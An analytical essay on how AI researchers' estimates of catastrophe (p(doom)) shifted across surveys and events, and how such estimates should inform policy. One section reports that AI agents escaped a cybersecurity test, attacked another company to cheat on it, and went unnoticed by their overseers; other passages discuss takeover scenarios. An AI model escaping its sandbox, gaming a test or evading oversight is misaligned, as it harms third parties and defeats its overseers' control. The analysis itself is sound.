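Comparing the 2022 and 2023 surveys helps separate researchers' views on timing from their views on danger, because the question tells respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point and sets no deadline. Expecting HLMI thirteen years sooner is therefore no reason by itself to change the answer, but it would change a p(doom) with a deadline. Suppose someone held the typical view in both years, with a 50% chance of HLMI by the date in the survey and a 5% chance that it would promptly end in disaster. They would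 have put the risk of disaster at 2.5% by 2060 when asked in 2022, and at 2.5% by 2047 when asked in 2023.

Earlier HLMI might be more dangerous, because people would have less time to learn how to control it. If respondents thought so, something else must have outweighed this concern. AI Impacts also surveyed authors from six publication venues instead of the previous two, but this probably didn't cause the fall, because authors from the old and new venues had similar opinions.

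People who want to show that researchers are worried sometimes cite an older survey figure. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, opens with the 48% from 2022. That figure is correct, but the next survey found 38%.

Researchers' attitudes changed in other ways that are not reflected in the 5% median. The median probability of an extremely good outcome dropped from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. The share who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. One of the central problems of AI safety is that an advanced system may give you exactly what you ask for instead of what you want, and respondents came to see this problem as more important and harder to solve.

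Either researchers came to see safety work as more valuable without thinking catastrophe more likely, or 5% is what many people write for a small but real risk. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, described in *Thousands of AI Authors*, gives some support to the second explanation. They put a similar question to authors from the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022, and got a median of 2%. Small differences in wording and in who replies are probably enough to move the median by a factor of two or so. That is more likely than researchers' fear of extinction having more than halved by 2019 and then returned to exactly where it had been.

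### The doubling in 2024

The median answer to the general question about extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. When answers bunch at round numbers, a few changes can double the median. In 2023, 47% of respondents who were asked the general question answered 10% or more. If another three in every hundred had answered 10% instead of 5%, that share would have reached about half and the median would have been 10%.

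(*Thousands of AI Authors* says in one passage that the 47% gave more than 10%, and elsewhere that they gave at least 10%. The second must be right. By the first reading, 51% of those asked the control question answered above 10%, and the median for that question would then have been above 10% too, when it was exactly 10%.)

The 51% that Portfolio and others quote for 2024 pools all three direct questions, so it isn't comparable with the 47% from one question in 2023. A fairer comparison would pool the 2023 answers in the same way, weighting each question by its number of respondents.

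| Measure | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, general question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, general question | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Mean, all three direct questions | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| Share giving at least 10%, all three direct questions | 46.5% | 51% |

A gap of four or five percentage points is more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size (2,637 answers in 2023 and 1,489 in 2024), so something probably changed. The change may have been in who answered rather than in anyone's opinion. AI Impacts contacted people who had published in a particular year, so the two rounds reached different, though overlapping, sets of researchers, and the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

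Christiano's method of adjusting for selective replies suggests that a small change in who replied could explain the increase. The odds that a respondent gave at least 10% rose from 0.87 to 1.04, a factor of 1.2. If worried researchers' willingness to reply, relative to everyone else's, was 1.2 times as high in 2024 as in 2023, the share would have risen by this much without anyone changing their mind. Christiano thought that opinions about risk might affect replies by a factor of up to 1.5, so a shift of 1.2 between rounds is plausible.

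Even if the rise was genuine, a single forecaster would need evidence only about 1.1 times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't to go from 16.6% to 18.2%. Going from 5% to 10% would take evidence 2.1 times as probable. The headline about a doubling suggests that researchers had seen something much more alarming than the averages imply. Anyone who takes the 2024 rise as a sign of growing danger would also have to explain why they don't take the larger fall on the five-outcome question a year earlier as a sign of growing safety.

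### Hinton, Bengio and Christiano

Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind is the best known. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or more. In the spring of 2023 he left Google and told the *New York Times* that he no longer believed this. In interviews at the time, he gave reasons from his own field. He said that large language models such as GPT-4 knew far more than any person despite having far fewer connections than a human brain, which made him suspect that they had a better way of learning. He also said that many copies of a model could learn different things and share them instantly, which people cannot do.

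Yoshua Bengio similarly said in a TED talk, according to IBTimes Australia, that AI he had once thought decades or centuries away might arrive within a few years. Unlike climate change, he says, AI may not give people decades to respond. He is especially worried about systems that act on their own instead of only answering questions.

Both men cited evidence that had surprised them, as one would hope if their changes of mind were well founded. But most of that evidence was about how soon machines would overtake people. The arguments that such machines might be hard to control were already years old. Neither man seems to have published a p(doom) before 2023, so we can't measure how far each one moved, but a change in expected timing alone could explain a dramatic change of mind.

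The median estimate of extinction risk was the same in AI Impacts' October 2023 survey as in the previous round, although Hinton's and Bengio's warnings had been in the news for months. It should have risen if researchers simply followed their most famous colleagues. The warnings may still have influenced individual respondents.

Paul Christiano took the risk of AI takeover seriously long before 2023. In April 2023, he put it at about 20%, with no fixed date. Later that year, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that would collect most of the sun's energy, and a 40% chance by 2040. If only AI about that powerful could take over, his estimate of the risk of a takeover by 2030 must have been below 15%, and probably well below it. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's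 human extinction warning*, reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term."

The new part of Christiano's 2026 statement is "very near term". He could have raised his estimate of a takeover in the next few years from 2% to 8% and still put the chance of one at any time at about 20%. Or he may have become more pessimistic about control as well. "Meaningful" could describe either, since it isn't a number, and people who worry about extinction may call a 1% risk meaningful. Separate estimates for the arrival of powerful AI and for what happens afterwards, like those he published in 2023, would show whether his view of control had changed too. He made the statement about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked another company, but the timing doesn't show how much of his change of mind came from that incident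 rather than from faster progress in general.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

Opinions can also change without new developments in the world. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Attendees estimated the risk before and after.

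*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys. They were members of the public, university staff and students, few of them AI researchers, and they chose a range instead of writing a number. Their median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (61%) gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

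| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All these groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with everyone else. The pattern most likely arose because the arguments were new to some people and familiar to others. The fall among the self-described experts comes from only two people and could easily be chance.

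In some ways this measures change better than the ESPAI does, because Kestin and Soares compared the same people's answers to the same question about an hour apart. The question assumed that AI companies would go on largely without outside interference, so the answers are conditional estimates. AI did not become more dangerous during the evening, and the audience saw no new experiment. A good argument can still justify a change by showing people a consequence of what they already knew. But the audience's increased worry is evidence mostly of how persuasive the argument was, so judging whether the change was justified requires examining the argument itself.

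The estimates may also have risen because people who had just heard a speaker argue that everyone will die felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Average confidence rose too, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among newcomers, who had heard the arguments at only one event. Soares, whose talk the study evaluated, is one of its two authors.

Anyone who goes to a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can guess what the speaker will say. A consistent attendee should allow for this in advance and change their estimate only if the case is stronger or weaker than they expected. They all heard the same talk, which may have been better than most of them expected, so the audience could have been consistent even though 29 people raised their estimates and only six lowered them. If audiences raised their estimates by about the same amount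 at every such event, that would be much harder to explain as consistent behavior.

The study gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the rise. This compares the hypothesis that the event tended to push estimates upwards with the hypothesis that people who changed their estimates were equally likely to go either way. It doesn't measure how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Someone whose estimate moved as the mean did, from 50.5% to 56.9%, was treating the evening as evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

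Similar shifts could happen among machine learning researchers. In Severin Field's survey, most AI experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. If such arguments spread through the field, the ESPAI's averages might rise over several years without any new sign that AI systems are dangerous.

### Shorter timelines in November 2026

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group's main evidence is its estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company.

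Patel announced a similar change three days later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics.

These are large revisions, and the people who made them could cite recent evidence, but neither is an estimate of danger. Their effect on a p(doom) depends on whether it has a deadline. Suppose someone accepts the new forecasts and raises their estimate of the chance that AI will outdo every expert by 2030 from 25% to 75%. If they think such AI would be as dangerous as before, their estimate of a takeover by 2030 should triple. But their estimate of a takeover at any time should stay the same if they had always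 been sure that somebody would eventually build it.

Scribner notes that many AI leaders and researchers expect p(doom) to rise when artificial general intelligence arrives. People who hold that view can easily take evidence that it will arrive sooner as evidence that it is more dangerous. That inference needs a further reason, and the November evidence provides one, though it isn't decisive. If AI speeds up AI research, developers may have only weeks to test each system before building a more powerful one. But AI might also speed up research on keeping AI under control, and whether the danger grows depends on which kind of research goes faster.

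The mathematical results are less direct evidence about whether people can control AI. They show that AI can solve problems that the best mathematicians couldn't, which makes it more plausible that it could outwit people at other things. But a computer can check every step of a proof, so mathematicians don't need to trust the system that wrote it. Nobody has a comparable way to check what a system would do if it could seize power.

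Researchers who expect powerful AI soon often don't expect disaster. In the small Cybernews survey of October 2026, according to Playtech, 22.3% of the researchers thought that artificial general intelligence already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years, but only 9.7% of the sample expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be extremely negative. Cybernews defined general intelligence as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual work. That is a much lower bar than HLMI, so the survey's dates aren't comparable with those in the ESPAI.

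### What the July incident should have changed

In late July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. The OpenAI researchers running the test had not known what the agents were doing. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. According to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr, the people who predict catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, but the incident and its aftermath brought their fears into public view.

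The Los Angeles Times described such behaviour as partly what "AI doomers" had long worried about. The incident was close to what they had predicted, so by Bayes' rule it should make them only slightly more worried. The following example uses invented numbers to compare two researchers who wrote down, at the start of 2026, how likely they thought an incident like this was by the end of the year.

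| | Expected an incident | Did not expect one |
|---|---|---|
| p(doom) beforehand | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of an incident if catastrophe is coming | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of an incident if it isn't | 80% | 10% |
| p(doom) after an incident | 11.1% | 5.8% |
| p(doom) after a year without one | 5.3% | 1.6% |

The researcher who expected an incident hardly changes her estimate, because she thought one would probably happen even in a world where everything turns out well. A year without an incident should have changed it more, cutting it almost in half. The sceptic nearly triples his estimate but still ends up less worried than she is. Geoffrey Irving responded roughly as one would expect the first researcher to. He had settled on about 50% some years earlier, and he gave the same figure after the incident.

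The sceptic's estimate rises because he thought an incident was three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Surprise alone would not justify the change. If he had been sure that OpenAI's test environments were secure, and had given an escape a 5% chance in either kind of world, July's escape would have astonished him. It should have lowered his opinion of OpenAI's security but left his p(doom) unchanged.

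Similar incidents disclosed by other companies should also have moved him less each time. Developers build and test their agents in similar ways, so one underlying weakness may have caused all the incidents, and once he had seen the first, he should have expected others to come to light. If he treated three of them as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, his estimate would rise too far, from 2% to about 36%.

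Many machine learning researchers fall somewhere between these two people. In 2023, 82% of those AI Impacts surveyed thought it likely that in 2043 some leading systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. A researcher who expected agents to cheat like this in twenty years, and saw it happen in three, has learned more about the speed of progress than about whether AI can be controlled.

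Someone who had predicted the incident in outline could still change her estimate because of its details. Hundreds of agents worked together, which she might not have expected for several years, and the people in charge didn't know. That should make her more pessimistic about how soon developers would notice a serious attempt to take over. But the agents attacked mainly to cheat on the test. If she had predicted that the first large escape would be a bid for money or computing power, she should be a little relieved.

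The incident tells us much less about what would happen after an escape. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* raises the question of how AI would get from breaking into other computers to breeding and spreading a deadly virus, which takes laboratories, materials and a good deal of luck. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answered that a much smarter system could trick a person into doing the work, since scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. The reasons to doubt that answer were the same in August as in June. The incident is also little help in judging the danger that David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, described to the Los Angeles Times. He fears that people will choose to hand over power to AI, one decision at a time, which wouldn't require an agent to escape.

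Heidy Khlaaf told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Forecasters can partly meet this objection by saying beforehand which incidents would change their minds and by how much. Worried experts and sceptics did this in their 2023 discussions when they named, as evidence that would change their minds, a finding by METR or a similar group that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. An AI system leaving a test environment to cheat is some way short of that. Without a record of what would change their minds, worried researchers can claim to have foreseen every incident, and sceptics can dismiss each one afterwards as a software fault.

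A frightening incident can also lower the risk by changing what people do. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development on September 12, 2026, and Sam Altman agreed with him. A researcher who thinks the incident made a slowdown more likely could reasonably raise her estimate of how hard AI is to control but leave her p(doom) unchanged. Irving was not much reassured. He told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how trapped they are in a race, and that any of them could stop.

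## What decisions can the estimates support?

Researchers' p(doom) estimates are good enough to justify cheap precautions and more research into the danger. They can't settle whether governments should ban superintelligence or slow AI development, because that also depends on how much such a measure would reduce the risk and how much it would cost. Experts can estimate both of these too, if asked.

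### How campaigners and politicians use the numbers

In 2023, hundreds of scientists and technology executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman was among them, according to NDTV. The statement gave no probability. Someone who put the risk at 1% could have signed it as readily as someone who put it at 50%, because even a 1% chance of extinction is enough to make reducing it a priority.

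In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cite that statement to support a much more drastic policy. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide ban on training any AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many. Inspectors would monitor any site with more than 16 top-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), and the ban could last for decades.

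They cite the 2023 statement alongside Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20%, Dario Amodei's of 10–25%, and the 38% of researchers in the 2023 ESPAI who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. They call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that governments take strict precautions against far less likely and less deadly accidents, such as those in the nuclear industry.

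That comparison is a good reason to do something about a 10% risk, but it doesn't show that a ban is better than licensing or a short pause. Scher and colleagues argue for the ban on other grounds, mainly that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align superintelligent AI. They also admit that their proposed agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian governments. A reader could accept their 10% estimate and still think these drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

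In 2026, calls for a slowdown relied more on insiders' warnings than on surveys. In July, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including some of the companies' co-founders, signed an open letter urging the US government to coordinate a global slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times. Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* reports that after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate of "over 10%" in September, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence and a pause in AI development, citing the admission by people building the technology that it could threaten humanity's future.

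Sanders and Representative Greg Casar then unveiled a bill to do both. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department has set safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes supporters who work at AI companies, including Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. When he gave his one-in-three estimate in October, Alex Turner called for slowing only the largest training runs, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

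Sanders's argument would work just as well if Hubinger had said 3%. The exact figure matters more once people have to decide how much to give up, and by then those repeating it have often changed it.

### Misquoting the median

In November 2026, Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the proposed agreement, told the broadcaster TVW that the median view among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts was roughly "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". The 10% is the median for extinction *or* a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and people could survive the loss of power. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace warns against leaving out that second outcome, partly because "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does.

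Scher also added "if we keep building it". AI Impacts didn't tell respondents to assume that development would continue, so some may have allowed for the chance that people stop. Their estimates would then be higher than 10% if they assumed that development continued. This addition may therefore understate what researchers said, although Scher's other change overstates it.

A news site made a mistake in the opposite direction when it reported the 5% median from 2023 as 5% of experts seeing a high chance of extinction. Its readers would have thought the other 95% were unworried. At least half the respondents gave 5% or more, and between 41% and 51%, depending on the question, gave about 10% or more, according to a passage from the survey paper that IFLScience quotes. IFLScience made a smaller error by calling the 5% a mean.

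### When a precaution pays for itself

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and that a safety measure costs 0.5 units and cuts the risk by a tenth. (These numbers, and those in the table below, are invented.) The measure is worth its cost if

risk × share of the risk removed × loss > cost

At a risk of 5%, the measure prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.1 × 100, or 0.5 units, which equals its cost. It is worth adopting only if the risk is above 5%. Someone who relied on the ESPAI's median answer to the general question would have been undecided in 2023, when the median was 5%, and in favour after the 2024 round, when it was 10%. Someone who relied on the mean would have been in favour both times, so the decision can depend on which average is used.

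A commenter on Hanania's post about expert disagreement argues that policy should be very similar whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%, because in both cases we should try to make the risk many times smaller. That is true of only some measures.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even risk | Net benefit at 2% | Net benefit at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report dangerous failures | 0.02 | 2% | 1% | +0.02 | +0.32 |
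| The measure above | 0.5 | 10% | 5% | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Long worldwide ban | 15 | 50% | 30% | −14 | −6.5 |

With these numbers, reporting is worthwhile whether the risk is 2% or 17%, and the ban is worthwhile at neither. Only the decision about the middle measure depends on which estimate is right. If the ban cost 5 units instead of 15, its break-even risk would be 10%, so the decision about the ban would depend on the estimate too.

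How a government should spend a fixed budget for preventing an AI catastrophe doesn't depend on p(doom). The money should go to whatever removes the largest share of the risk, whether that risk is 2% or 17%.

The size of the loss can matter more than the probability. Someone who counts the people who would never be born might put the loss at 10,000 units. Every break-even risk in the table would then be a hundred times lower, and even the ban would be worthwhile at a 2% risk. Two people with the same p(doom) can disagree about a ban because only one of them counts future generations.

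The benefits a ban would give up aren't fixed either. Another comment under Hanania's post points out that an AI able to cure all diseases is also much more likely to be able to kill us. If superhuman AI is possible, banning it gives up enormous benefits and removes most of the danger. If it is impossible, the ban has little effect on either. Anyone weighing those benefits against the risk should therefore use the risk *if* superhuman AI arrives, which is higher than the overall risk.

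Uncertainty about how well a measure would work doesn't always change the break-even risk. If a measure has a 50% chance of cutting the risk by a fifth and a 50% chance of doing nothing, the average cut is still a tenth and the break-even risk is still 5%. If it has a 50% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and otherwise does nothing, the break-even risk doubles to 10%. If it is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by a tenth, it isn't worth adopting at any p(doom). For people who expect restrictions to increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, a higher estimate is a reason to oppose restrictions more strongly.

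The measure's value also depends on whether it would work in the situations where the danger is greatest. Suppose someone thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be easy to control, with a 2% risk of catastrophe, or hard to control, with an 18% risk. Their average risk is 10%. The measure removes a fifth of the risk if control is easy and none if control is hard, so on average it removes a tenth. Multiplying these two averages by a loss of 100 units suggests a benefit of 1 unit, twice the cost of 0.5. The real benefit is only 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.2 units. If the measure worked only when control is hard, the benefit would be 1.8 units. Someone given only a single p(doom) and a single figure for effectiveness couldn't tell these cases apart.

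### Low estimates that already count on governments

Another of Hanania's readers says it is invalid to argue, as some people do, that governments needn't regulate AI because forecasters aren't very worried about a disaster. The reader's reason is that the forecasters may be predicting that regulation will prevent the disaster. Similarly, a passenger may think a crash is unlikely because she expects the driver to brake, but the driver still has to brake.

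Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that governments will act, leaving a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance that they won't, leaving an 11% risk. The overall estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11%, or 2%. It would be a mistake to quote the 2% as proof that action is unnecessary, because this forecaster believes that action cuts the risk from 11% to 1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Some forecasters wrote that they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The institute doesn't report how much this expectation lowered their estimates,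 but those forecasters ought to become more worried if governments keep failing to act after warnings.

High estimates have the reverse problem. Marcus Williams gave 70% on the assumption that nobody acts, so we can't infer from it how likely extinction is if somebody does. Someone else might give 70% because they think no law would help, and that estimate wouldn't support any particular law. To use estimates for policy, we need each person to estimate at least the risk with the policy and the risk without it.

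### The Delphi study of 24 risks

Grace says the ESPAI's forecasts are often a better reason for urgent, more detailed analysis than for acting on the exact numbers. The largest recent attempt at such analysis is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025.

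The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts came from academia, industry, government and civil society, and many worked on policy or risk rather than machine learning. Each rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24 that included fraud, unemployment and misaligned AI. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks, and again assuming that both made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

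| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 without further measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts estimated that, without further measures, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With further measures, they still put five above 10% and all 24 at 5% or more.

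The percentages in the table look far more alarming than most forecasts for 2030, but they cover much smaller disasters, and none of them is a p(doom). An outcome counts as "catastrophic" here if it involves more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or, for harms that are hard to count, something like the global collapse of democracy. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people. The financial threshold is lower still, given that Americans alone reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025.

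Saeri and colleagues asked experts about each risk separately and didn't estimate an overall chance of catastrophic harm, although NDTV summarised the study as finding a 10% chance that AI causes such harm within five years. We can't calculate the overall chance by adding up the 24 figures, because one event could belong to several categories, such as a cyberattack by a system with dangerous capabilities. If the experts' answers are consistent, the overall chance must be at least as high as the highest single risk.

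The comparison between the two scenarios is more useful for policy than the percentages themselves. The experts thought pragmatic measures would remove about 44% of the risk from dangerous capabilities and nearly 60% of the risk from competition, which are the kind of estimates the break-even calculation needs. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the measures in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined safety tests and another an international treaty. They also didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost. The result supports taking some action, but not any particular law.

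The researchers also asked the experts who should act, which a p(doom) can't show. The experts gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the public most vulnerable. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told the University of Queensland (2026) that competition gives laboratories and governments little incentive to slow down or invest enough in safety, so laws and treaties "may become necessary". His conclusion goes beyond the survey results but is a reasonable inference from them, because a company that slows down alone mostly helps its rivals.

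Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. Some experts nominated themselves, and 79% were from Europe or North America. If the experts exaggerate all the risks by about the same factor, their percentages are too high, but their ranking of the risks and their estimates of the share of risk that mitigation would remove should still be roughly right.

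### Forecasting what a policy would do

A government choosing between policies would learn more from a forecast about a specific policy than from a p(doom) estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

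The institute then asked what would happen if governments required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, and if developers put safeguards on their models. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that the experts' estimates fell back close to the baseline. Assuming a fall from 1.5% to about 0.3%, the measures would prevent an average of at least 1,200 deaths a year (0.012 × 100,000). A health ministry could compare that with the cost of screening. The experts may be wrong, but their estimates are about measures the ministry could take.

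Such questions need careful wording, because a forecast that assumes a policy may reflect more than the policy's effect. Governments are most likely to ban a technology after something frightening happens. A forecaster might therefore give a higher risk of catastrophe in futures with a ban than in futures without one, even while believing that the ban makes people safer. To avoid this, the question should compare the same law passing and failing on a fixed date, with everything before that date the same.

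The institute's 2026 forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress have this weakness as an argument for a slowdown. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. Forecasters agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, which is a reason to think a deliberate slowdown would help. But progress might also be slow because the technology has reached its limits, and the later risk would then be low because of those limits, which no law could reproduce.

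*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests asking AI experts in both the United States and China what the risks are and which methods are most promising for each. It predicts that the answers would be contradictory, with no clear majority, but might reveal unexpected agreement between the two countries. Even a short list of measures that both groups favoured would help negotiators more than each group's average p(doom).

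Governments could also use questions that resolve soon enough to affect their decisions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters to find events that would change their estimates of extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions and asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. A question scores well only if both numbers are large enough, since forecasters are unlikely to learn much from asking about an event that almost certainly won't happen, even if it would change their minds a lot.

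Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. One of the best was whether AI systems will shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Even that question scored only 3.6% of the maximum, so knowing its answer would still leave most of the uncertainty. Most questions had only eight raters, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study. Still, legislators could agree in advance that such an event would trigger a stricter rule, without agreeing on a p(doom).

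Experiments can provide answers even sooner. In 2025, Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also said such an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in skill.

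The forecasters' estimates also moved much closer together, which had not happened with the extinction estimates in the 2022 tournament despite months of argument. But the forecasters had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.
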